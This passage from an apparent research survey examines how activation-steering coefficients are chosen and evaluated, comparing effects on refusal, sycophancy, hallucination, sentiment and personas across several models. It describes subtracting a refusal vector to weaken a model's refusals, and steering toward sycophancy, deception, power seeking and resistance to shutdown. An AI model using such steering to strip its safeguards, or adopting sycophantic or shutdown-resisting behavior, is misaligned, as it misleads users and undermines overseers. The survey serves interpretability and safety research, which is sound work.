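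Benchmarks measure the lost ability directly, but researchers must choose how to combine the scores. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An average loss of 3 points could mean a loss of 3 points on every measure or 33 points on one. Raj instead applies the limit to the worst benchmark, which gives a lower breaking point. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. The damage curve can therefore differ between positive and negative coefficients even close to zero.

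A cheaper measure is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. It is zero if steering changes nothing. For a small coefficient c, Luo and colleagues approximate it as

KL ≈ ½·c²·vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. This has the same form as the cross-entropy formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, with vᵀFv in place of Var(M). Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, use a KL limit to discard settings that disturb ordinary instructions too much. They then test ten behaviors they did not steer, among them sycophancy and moral judgment, since a change in those can be damage too.

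### Choosing the grid

The grid has to suit the model. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, the best coefficients were 10 to 15 for Llama 3 8B and 200 to 225 for Qwen 2 7B. Someone who used the Llama grid on Qwen would probably conclude that Qwen cannot be steered. Planning the grid in relative strength avoids most of this problem.

Siu and colleagues tried whole numbers from −3 to 3, which would miss any window lying entirely between 0 and 1. If the scale of the window is unknown, spacing the coefficients by equal ratios works better than spacing them by equal steps, because it locates a low onset and a high breaking point with the same relative precision.

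The grid should cover both positive and negative coefficients and extend in each direction until the damage score crosses its limit. It should also be fine enough to show whether coefficients near a good one also work well. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, found response curves with isolated peaks. When two coefficients score about equally, they choose the one in the more stable part of the curve.

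### Choosing on one split and confirming on another

When the best of many coefficients is chosen by its score on a set of questions, that score is usually partly luck. Kelkar and colleagues therefore split their questions in half, chose each coefficient on the tuning half and kept it fixed for the test. They reshuffled the questions for the test runs, so some overlap remained, but 85 to 88% of the test questions were not used in tuning. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to score it, which they acknowledge may make the results look somewhat too good.

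Whether a study counts damage when selecting a coefficient also matters. Kelkar and colleagues choose the coefficient whose effect is furthest from that of ten random vectors, and flag degraded models separately. Ding and colleagues likewise select on behavior and test capability afterward. Either rule can yield a coefficient above the breaking point. Herbster and colleagues, like Raj, exclude coefficients that do too much damage before comparing the rest.

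Testing a coefficient on held-out questions of the same kind does not show whether it works on new kinds of prompts. Yang and colleagues chose a coefficient for mean-difference vectors in English and tested it on Gemma 2 2B in four other languages. The gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31 on a two-point scale, but the loss of relevance to the instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The upper end of a window measured in English would have been too high for those languages.

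### Raj's frontier study

Raj carried out the whole procedure on four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj followed these steps for each model and behavior.

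1. Build a CAA vector at every layer from one part of the questions, between 204 and 900 depending on the behavior.
2. On 68 to 300 validation questions, try every layer at −1 and 1. Then test the nine layers around the best one at coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. At that layer, measure each coefficient's effect on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), with 1,418 to 1,500 questions each. Compute a 95% confidence interval for each change in accuracy. The coefficient is within budget if even the lowest end of the three intervals shows a loss no larger than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
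4. For each direction, choose the coefficient within budget that moves the behavior most. If no nonzero coefficient helps, keep zero.
5. Freeze the choice and repeat both tests on new questions. The coefficient survives if the interval for the behavioral gain lies above zero and all three benchmarks stay within budget again.

The table shows how the 56 cases came out under each budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
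|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 | 76.8% |

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings that the three budgets produced, the average gain in two-choice probability was nearly the same on the validation questions (12.5 points) as on the test questions (12.4 points). At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 coefficients kept their effect on behavior, but only 9 passed the capability test. At the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 passed the capability test.

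Some of the capability failures probably come from the selection rule. Gains tend to grow with the coefficient, so the rule often picks the strongest coefficient that fits the budget. That leaves little margin, and a new sample of questions can easily put it over the limit. This would also explain why survival hardly rose between 3 and 5 points, since a looser budget mostly leads to a stronger coefficient instead of a wider margin. A user who wants a setting that holds up on new questions could select under a 2-point budget and confirm under a 3-point one.

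The survival rate is therefore a poor guide to the width of a window, and the models' ranking by survival rate changes between 1 point and 3 points. At 1 point, 4 of 5 nonzero coefficients survived for Mistral, 0 of 3 for Llama 2, and 5 of 16 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 combined. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, 12 of 14. The rate for the two Llama models combined was 20 of 27.

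The benchmark that set the limit also varied by model. For Llama 3.1 it was mostly MMLU, and for the other three it was often HellaSwag. Leaving HellaSwag out of the budget would have raised many breaking points in those three models but few in Llama 3.1.

### What the controls rule out

A vector can change a behavior score because it represents the intended concept, or because any sufficiently large disturbance would change the score. In each of the 109 settings, Raj compared the CAA vector with three sets of 20 control vectors. The table counts the settings in which the CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls. With 20 vectors, this roughly means beating all of them.

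| Model | Layers chosen | Average CAA gain | Beat random | Beat label-shuffled | Beat KL-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 16.8 points | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 8.8 points | 29 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 16.3 points | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 8.1 points | 24 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

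The random vectors had the same length as the CAA vector and used the same coefficient. Their average gain was close to zero, so vector length alone can't explain the CAA vector's gain. This is a fairly easy test to pass because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction and usually disturbs the model less than a steering vector of equal length. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, random vectors left perplexity near normal at coefficients where some steering vectors raised it sharply.

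KL matching corrects for that difference. Raj took random directions and adjusted their coefficients until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did, to within 10%. This worked for 94.7% of the controls, but only 82% in Mistral. The matched vectors also had almost no average effect on the behavior, so general disruption cannot explain the CAA gains.

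For the label-shuffled control, Raj kept the contrasting pairs but randomly chose which answer to subtract from the other in each pair. If the averaging procedure alone produced the effect, these vectors would work too. Their average gain was again near zero, but that average is misleading, as Luo and colleagues showed with 320 shuffled vectors on Qwen3 14B. About a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

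Suppose most pair differences lie along one line. Random signs make the differences partly cancel, but what remains still lies near that line. Rescaling it to full length restores a strong steering vector, which points forward in about half the draws and backward in the rest. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the part along the line and the total length shrink at the same rate. The forward and backward vectors cancel when averaged. So the modest result for Llama 3.1, 17 of 32, may be due less to a weakness in the CAA vector than to shuffled vectors that still resemble it.

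Controls also help find the onset. If random vectors move the score by 3 points at some coefficient, a 3-point change from the steering vector at that coefficient is not evidence that the vector is steering the behavior.

### Losses outside the budget

Raj then tested the coefficients chosen under the 3-point budget on two tasks not used to select them. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63% on average, and the increase had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks.

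The GSM8K figure is uncertain for any single case. Raj used 64 questions, so each answer changes the score by 1.6 points. If steering changes the outcome on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval extends about 11 points to either side of the estimate. The intervals for 42 of the 56 cases included zero. The other 14 showed a clear loss, but chance alone would produce only one or two. The average loss is probably real, although all cases used the same 64 questions, so anything unusual about those questions affects every case.

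One likely reason for the gap is that GSM8K requires a chain of written steps, where a small disturbance at each token can add up, while the three protected benchmarks only compare prepared answers. Those benchmarks also do not test whether the model can finish a reply. In free-text tests with coefficients from the same 3-point budget, Llama 3.1 failed to stop within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Those coefficients are arguably past the breaking point for long written answers.

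### Windows that look too narrow or too wide

Sampling noise can make a window look empty under the 1-point budget. Suppose steering leaves accuracy unchanged on average but flips 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy then runs from about −1 to +1 point, which is enough to use up the budget. Under the 3-point budget, steering could flip about 35% of the answers, with the same even split, before the interval reached the limit. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions, about 6,000 per benchmark. With fewer, it is better to report the estimated loss alongside the interval, so that readers can tell real damage from a lack of data.

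Raj's grid can also miss the top of a window because it stops at −2 and 2. If the strongest coefficient tested is still within budget, the breaking point lies beyond it, and the best gain may be larger than the one reported.

The choice of layer can also narrow a window. Raj chose each layer for its effect on behavior and measured capability only at that layer. A neighboring layer with a slightly smaller effect might damage capability much less, and its window could be wider. Testing this would require running the capability sweep, already the most compute-intensive part of the procedure, at several layers.

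## Refusal, sycophancy and sentiment compared

Refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sentiment are standard demonstrations of activation steering. The evidence only partly supports their reputation for working cleanly over a wide range of coefficients. Subtracting a sycophancy vector makes most models agree less, but adding one often does little. Steering changes refusal a lot in multiple-choice tests and hardly at all in written answers. Sentiment shifts easily, although lenient scoring makes its usable range look wider than it is.

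### Written answers

In the free-text part of the frontier study, Raj asked each of the four models 24 open questions per behavior. Raj steered the models with one negative and one positive coefficient, selected for each model and behavior under the 3-point capability budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every reply from 0 to 4 for the target behavior, without information about the model or the steering.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
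|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy increases consistently as the coefficient goes from negative to positive, and subtracting its vector has about twice the effect of adding it. Subtracting the refusal vector lowers refusal by 0.37. Adding it also lowers refusal, by 0.11, though a difference that small could be noise. Adding or subtracting the hallucination vector raises hallucination by about 0.22.

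The same hallucination vectors work better on multiple-choice questions. Raj tested them on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and sign. The average shift was about 4 percentage points each way. So steering can make a model favor the truthful one of two given answers even when it makes the model write more falsehoods in free text. This is probably because any disturbance makes free text a little less accurate, which raises the hallucination score whichever way the vector points.

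The averages also leave out the worst runs, because Raj dropped every prompt on which a steered Llama 3.1 never finished its reply. The refusal scores, including the 2.25, therefore cover only 89 of 96 sets of replies. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ones, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

### Refusal

Panickssery and colleagues built their refusal vector from questions that a model should not answer directly, pairing each with one answer that declines and one that complies. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the activations at phrases such as "I cannot help" align with the vector. Steering with it also affects a milder reluctance unrelated to safety. When asked for its favorite planet, the model replied at coefficient 2 that an AI assistant has no personal preferences, while at −2 it wrote as a "space enthusiast" and picked Earth.

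Panickssery and colleagues measured refusal and sycophancy in two ways. The multiple-choice figures below are average probabilities of the answer that shows the behavior. The free-text figures are scores from GPT-4, which was told to use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Test | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 7B, multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Refusal, 13B, multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
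| Refusal, 7B, free text | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Sycophancy, 7B, multiple choice | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy, 13B, multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, 7B, free text | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

In multiple choice, a refusal steering coefficient of 1 already has a strong effect, and subtracting the vector has a larger effect than adding it in both models. If onset means a change of 10 percentage points, the 7B model reaches it by a coefficient of 1 in both directions, while the 13B model does so only when the vector is subtracted. The same coefficients have no effect on the 7B model's written answers.

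One reason for the split may be that a written reply can refuse and comply at once, which a multiple-choice answer cannot do. The unsteered Llama 3.1 declined in one sentence when asked how to avoid paying taxes. With the refusal vector subtracted, it still opened by declining, then listed ordinary advice about deductions and retirement accounts. Raj chose this example for its contrast, so it is not typical, but it shows how steering can weaken a refusal without removing the words that a judge looks for.

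Steering toward more refusal has its own measurement problems. *Look Before You Steer* tests only this direction, using prompts from a safety benchmark and single features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate components. If a feature does not raise the refusal rate by 10 points at any coefficient up to 20, the study records its onset as above 20. The feature may be weak, or the model may already refuse more than 90% of the prompts, which leaves no room for a 10-point rise. The study also removes collapsed outputs before it calculates the refusal rate, so at high coefficients the rate can look normal even when few replies remain.

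### Sycophancy

The usual training pairs for a sycophancy vector describe a user, state the user's opinion and ask the model to choose between two lettered views. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the view that agrees with the user, and the other copy ends with the letter of the view that does not. A vector built from these pairs might encode deference to the user or agreement of any kind.

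*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) separates these possibilities by measuring how often a model agrees with each side of the same question. A sycophantic model agrees with both, so a good intervention should reduce agreement with opinions without reducing agreement with facts. At a strength of 2, steering cut agreement with the two sides of evenly balanced opinions by 92% and 75%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round, by 20%. So the vector mostly encodes agreement, and a coherence score would not detect the reduced agreement with facts.

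Kelkar and colleagues found no such loss. They gave Qwen 3 32B eight true and eight false claims, and with the sycophancy vector subtracted, the model still gave the correct fact for all 16. But eight true claims are too few to rule out a loss. If steering caused an error on each true claim with a probability of 20%, the model would still get all eight right about one time in six. The grader also checked only whether the reply contained the correct fact, so it could miss cases where the model disputed a true claim while stating the fact correctly.

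Different kinds of sycophancy can also need different vectors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built one vector for agreement with wrong factual claims and another for agreement with opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy over a range of 59%, while the factual vector changed factual sycophancy over a range of only 22%. Swapping the vectors reduced these ranges to 19% and 11%. In Gemma 3 12B, the two vectors were similar, with a cosine of 0.84, and either one worked for both kinds. A coefficient tuned on political opinions may therefore be far too weak for factual errors in one model and about right in another.

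Better pairs can improve both the effect and the coherence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three ways of building a vector for capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer after the user objects. One method added a short phrase to each reply in the pairs, such as an apology for the mistake or a statement of confidence in the earlier answer. This method steered capitulation most effectively and left the text most coherent.

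To reduce sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues chose steering coefficients of −2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and −200 for Qwen 3 32B, with vectors of length 1. In Gemma, this coefficient, the best of four tested, lowered the sycophancy rate by a modest 8.9 percentage points from a baseline of 59.7%. In Qwen, some of the steered conditions degraded at 500, the next value in the sweep. If the sycophancy vector behaves like those conditions, it starts to degrade in Qwen at no more than 2.5 times the coefficient that worked best.

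Text can still show some of the behavior when the coefficient is almost large enough to make it incoherent. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector from Llama 3 8B and found that large coefficients made the text less fluent and "brittle or pathological" in its contrarianism. A model that objects to everything will score very low on sycophancy, so this result would look like a success if judged only by the behavior score.

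Adding the sycophancy vector is less reliable than subtracting it. Raj built separate vectors from questions about language-processing research and about politics, and tested each on new questions from its own topic. Averaged over the four models and two topics, subtracting moved the two-choice probability by 7.3 percentage points in the intended direction, while adding moved it by 1.2. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 on the research questions, where subtracting moved the probability by 26.4 points and adding by 2.3. In Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2, adding the vector made the agreeing answer less likely in multiple choice, although it made written answers more sycophantic.

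### Sentiment

The early evidence for sentiment steering comes from Turner and colleagues, who used the vector from "Love" minus "Hate". The model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. They used a classifier to measure success and a GPT-3 model to measure the perplexity of the continuation.

| Model and direction | Success, unsteered | Success, steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
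|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| OPT 6.7B, to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |

These were good results for their time, and both directions worked in both models. But steering toward negative reviews failed more often than it succeeded, and perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. The choice of contrast also mattered. In GPT-2 XL, a vector from "Love" alone, with nothing subtracted, left completions of a prompt beginning "I hate you because" as hostile as before.

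Newer sweeps show the usable range more clearly. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad measured steering strength relative to the residual stream, as η does. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect on sentiment was largest at 0.087, and stronger steering reversed it as the text degenerated. In Mistral 7B, bamdad reports a stable sentiment vector that raised the score by 0.65, but warns against comparing this figure with gains in formality, which were scored on another scale. The same caution applies to refusal, sycophancy and sentiment, because their scores have no common unit.

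Taimeskhanov and colleagues included joy and depression in their sweeps of eleven models and found mostly S-shaped curves for both. Their judge accepted any related word, even in nonsense, so the curves give little indication of where the text became incoherent.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used three raters and scored sentiment and coherence separately. No rater judged a text steered toward joy as negative or a text steered toward anger as positive. But the joyful texts averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while the angry ones averaged 2.43 and contained a great deal of profanity. Steering therefore succeeded in both directions if judged by sentiment alone, but the steering toward anger was far too strong by any reasonable coherence limit. The study suggests that it pushed activations out of the curved region that normally represents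 emotions. The vector may also have captured the intensity of negative feeling more than anger itself, which would explain the profanity.

### Does sentiment look easy because single words express it?

Lenient scoring probably accounts for part of the usable range measured for sentiment. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered toward depression at a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "sadness", "despair" and "discomfort". A lenient judge can still give gloomy words like these a high sentiment score when the output no longer depends on the prompt.

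Sycophancy can't be scored this way. Whether "I agree" is sycophantic depends on what the user believes, so a model that ignores the prompt agrees with some users and contradicts others. Refusal falls between sentiment and sycophancy, because a model can refuse with a stock phrase but has to distinguish between requests to refuse usefully. If this account is right, sentiment scores should hold up at coefficients where sycophancy scores have drifted toward chance. A good test would sweep both behaviors in the same model at the same relative strengths, with a judge that rejects nonsense.

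Turner and colleagues made GPT-2 XL's completions abusive by adding a vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. They then tried the difference between the two words' embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer runs. Adding this at layer 20 had at most a very small effect, so the layers in between seem to contribute most of the full vector's effect. However, Turner and colleagues note that residual stream vectors are much shorter in the earliest layers, so the embedding difference was probably also much shorter than the full vector, which could explain its weak effect. Rescaling it to the full vector's length would have separated the two explanations.

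### Why adding and subtracting differ

The usual explanation for the asymmetry in refusal is that a chat model trained to refuse has little room to refuse more. Under the belief model, coefficients of 1 and −1 should shift the log-odds of refusal by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the baseline probability of refusal is 95%, raising the log-odds by one unit gives 98%, while lowering them by one unit gives 87%. Subtracting the vector therefore changes the probability more than twice as much as adding it, even though the shift in log-odds is the same size.

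If the baseline alone explains the asymmetry, converting the results to log-odds should eliminate it. Panickssery and colleagues measured refusal in Llama 2 13B with three system prompts, which allows a rough test.

| System prompt | Baseline | Change at −1 | Change at 1 | Log-odds change at −1 | Log-odds change at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 0.74 | −0.33 | +0.09 | −1.41 | +0.54 |
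| None | 0.78 | −0.22 | +0.08 | −1.02 | +0.55 |
| Always refuse | 0.95 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −1.43 | −0.50 |

With no system prompt, subtracting has 2.75 times the effect of adding in probability and 1.9 times in log-odds. Lack of room therefore explains a good part of the asymmetry in this model but not all of it. With the instruction to always refuse, adding the vector lowers refusal slightly, which lack of room cannot explain at all. (The log-odds here come from averages over 50 questions, so they are only approximate.)

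Sycophancy in written answers from Llama 2 7B fits the explanation much better. The baseline score is 0.58 out of 10, so it has far more room to rise than to fall, and adding the vector changes it about twice as much as subtracting the vector does. Treating the scores as fractions of 10 gives log-odds changes of nearly equal size, +0.85 for adding and −0.84 for subtracting.

The choice of benchmark can create this kind of asymmetry. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The finished models sided with a user's stated opinion 92 to 94% of the time, but gave up a correct answer only 43 to 68% of the time when the user objected to it. Because neither rate can exceed 100%, adding a sycophancy vector could raise the first by at most 8 points, but the second by more than 30.

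Baseline scores don't explain Raj's free-text results as well. Unsteered refusal averages 2.62 out of 4, so it could rise by more than a point, yet adding the vector does not raise it. The average could combine prompts that the models already refuse outright with harmless ones that they answer normally. Scores for the first group could not rise further, and the second might need much stronger steering. Scores for individual prompts would test this explanation. Unsteered sycophancy averages 2.29, near the middle of the scale, yet subtracting the vector has about twice the effect of adding it.

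A better explanation for these scores is that steering has two effects. One changes direction with the vector's sign, and the other is a general disturbance that pushes the score the same way for both signs. If the effects are additive and the positive and negative coefficients are about equal in magnitude, half the difference between the steered scores estimates the sign-dependent effect. The gap between their average and the baseline estimates the disturbance.

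| Behavior | Directed effect | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The disturbance is about the same size for all three behaviors, roughly a quarter of a point, but the directed effect is large for sycophancy, small for refusal and absent for hallucination. Adding the refusal vector fails because the disturbance is larger than the vector's directed effect.

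Random vectors provide some independent support. In Qwen 3 32B, Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors at a coefficient of 200 lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, though with wide variation. In that model, the disturbance therefore strengthens the effect of subtracting a sycophancy vector and weakens the effect of adding one. Gemma 2 27B barely reacted to random vectors, with an average change of −0.15, and its baseline of 59.7% left plenty of room for an increase. It would therefore be a good model for testing whether adding a sycophancy vector works. Kelkar and colleagues tried vectors for three agreeable roles there, such as "Peacekeeper", and these raised the log-odds by only 0.03. But the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, so they may have been the wrong directions.

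The capability budget could also produce an asymmetry, because Raj chose the negative and positive coefficients separately. If adding a vector reduces accuracy more than subtracting it does, the positive coefficient has to be smaller. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the refusal vector to Llama 2 13B lowered the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU from 0.63 to 0.59, while subtracting it gave 0.64. For sycophancy, adding the vector gave 0.64 and subtracting it gave 0.58. If Raj's models behave similarly, the budget may help explain why adding the refusal vector had so little effect, but it should also have favored adding the sycophancy vector, which had a weaker effect than subtracting it.

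For sentiment, the baseline success rate explains very little of the gain from steering. OPT and Llama 3 had similar baselines in the review experiment, but OPT gained 26 points when steered toward negative reviews and 12 toward positive ones, while Llama 3 gained 13 toward negative and 25 toward positive. Turner and colleagues chose the coefficient and layer by search, so the steering may have been stronger in some cases than in others. This seems likely because, in each model, perplexity rose by a larger factor in the direction that gained more.

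## Which kinds of behavior have wide or narrow windows

Behaviors that a model can express in many ways tend to have wider usable windows than those that require exact words or counts, or particular facts. Most studies that compare many behaviors fit this pattern, although they seem to disagree about whether style is easy or hard to steer.

An early sign of the spread comes from *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024), which reports a grid search on Llama 2 7B Chat. The search covered 14 coefficient sizes from 0.5 to 300, in both directions, at eight layers, and used two-option questions about five behaviors. The researchers discarded any setting that produced more than 5% invalid answers or made the model give the same answer more than 95% of the time, then kept the coefficient that changed the answers most. The table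 shows their choices for the two most effective layers.

| Behavior | Layer 10, adding | Layer 10, subtracting | Layer 15, adding | Layer 15, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Opposition to immigration | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Myopia (preferring quick rewards) | 10 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Wealth seeking | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | −20 | 2 | −5 |

At layer 10, the chosen coefficients differ by a factor of 20 in each direction. Unequal vector lengths probably account for part of this.

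The best coefficient shows roughly where the window is, but not how wide it is. Sycophancy has the largest negative coefficients in the table, but its vector had a negligible effect on the answers at layer 15. The search was therefore comparing coefficients that all did almost nothing, so the −5 isn't evidence that the model tolerates strong sycophancy steering. The 0.5 for agreeableness is also uncertain, because it was the smallest value in the grid and the true optimum could be lower.

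### Fifty behaviors in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025, renamed *What Can We Actually Steer?* in January 2026), Bas and Novak compared 50 behaviors in five categories. For each behavior they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behavior, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector is the mean difference between the two sets of activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question, in separate calls.

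The study tests steering coefficients from 1 to 20. It also compares steering to prompting the model with "You are [persona description]", followed by the question.

| Category | Examples | Trait score in the sweep | Steering against prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | lower peak, early decline | 90.8 against 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | deception, power seeking | lower peak, early decline | 71.3 against 69.4 |
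| Persona archetypes | vegan, pirate | among the highest peaks | 67.1 against 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | worst overall | 51.4 against 89.1 |
| Style and format cues | capital letters, double spacing | among the highest peaks | very mixed |

In the sweep, trait scores peaked at low or moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient grew, almost to zero at the largest values. For public figures, quality began to decline at relatively low coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting, improved with stronger steering.

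For most personas, a straight line fitted to the trait scores slopes downward, because most of the range from 1 to 20 lies beyond the peak. Using that slope to measure steerability would give these personas negative values, even though they reach some of the highest scores in the study at modest coefficients. With vectors that are not rescaled, a coefficient of 20 adds 20 times the average difference between the two sets of activations, so it is unsurprising that little of the text is usable at that strength. The grid also starts at 1, so it would miss any window that closes below that value.

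### Why the sweep and the comparison give different rankings

Personas and style cues have the highest peaks in the sweep, but personality traits score highest in the comparison. Bas and Novak base their main conclusion on the comparison, so it matters which ranking is right.

If the comparison used the same vectors as the sweep and one coefficient for every behavior, the sweep's peak for personality traits must be at least the 90.8 they scored in the comparison, and the peak for personas must be higher still. Well-tuned persona steering would then beat prompting, which scored 88.7. The 22-point deficit for personas would come from a coefficient that happened to suit personality traits better.

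Another possible explanation is that the sweep averages over questions, traits and vectors built from datasets of different sizes. Bas and Novak found for the vegan persona that vectors from small datasets peak at lower coefficients, and averaging curves that peak at different coefficients gives a lower, flatter curve. If personality traits peak at more widely scattered coefficients than personas do, they could look weak in the pooled sweep but strong in a comparison that tuned each trait separately. Bas and Novak do not state which coefficients the comparison used, so either explanation could be right.

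Neither ranking is good evidence about the usable window, because text does not have to make sense to score well on the trait. Over all steered trials, coherence averaged 49.3 and relevance 44.0, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. By the coherence limit of 75 in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, the average steered answer here was far too incoherent to use.

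The comparison also omits each category's unsteered score, which is needed to find an onset. A chat model probably scores high on agreeableness and conscientiousness without steering, so some of the 90.8 may not come from the vector.

Gains over prompting are also hard to interpret because they depend on how well the prompt works. Steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above prompting, one of the largest gains in Bas and Novak's study, and they conclude that such failures are easy to amplify. But a model trained to be accurate may not follow a prompt to hallucinate, which would make any other method look good by comparison. Raj's free-text results suggest that general damage to the text also raises hallucination scores, whichever way the vector points. For misalignment behaviors as a group, steering beat prompting by only 1.9 points, so losses on some behaviors must have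 offset the gains on others. In Llama, for example, psychopathy scored lower under steering than under prompting.

### One hundred and fifty concepts with a stricter test

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-nano to label 1.4 million steered answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered. To count as successful, an answer had to show the concept and answer the question coherently. The data cover 150 concepts, 50 ordinary instructions and three small models. GPT-5-nano's labels agreed well with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

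The concepts fall into three groups of 50. Low-level concepts are surface features, such as emojis, capital letters or a numbered list. Mid-level concepts describe how an answer proceeds, for example in a formal tone, with hedging or with a clarifying question. High-level concepts are personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering like a lawyer or mentioning physics. Fan and colleagues tested two kinds of vector, the mean difference and one taken from a trained classifier, and found these success rates:

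| Model | Vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | mean difference | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | classifier | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | mean difference | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | classifier | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | mean difference | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | classifier | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

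These rates are low partly because they average over every strength in the sweep, including strengths that are far too weak or too strong. The share of strengths that succeed is therefore a rough measure of the window's width. Of the 45 strengths in the mean-difference sweep, an average of about five worked for a low-level concept in Qwen3 1.7B and about eleven for a mid-level one. Fan and colleagues excluded every pair of concept and instruction for which the unsteered answer already succeeded, so a high baseline cannot inflate the rates.

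The list of concepts suggests that some surface features have no usable window, so the average could be low even if others have good ones. Four of the 50 low-level concepts require an exact number of sentences or bullet points, and about a dozen require particular words or phrases, such as ending with "Let me know if you have any questions". Fan and colleagues deliberately kept some targets that seemed impossible, including exactly three bullet points. Adding the same vector at every token can encourage bullet points, but there is no obvious way for it to make the model stop after the third.

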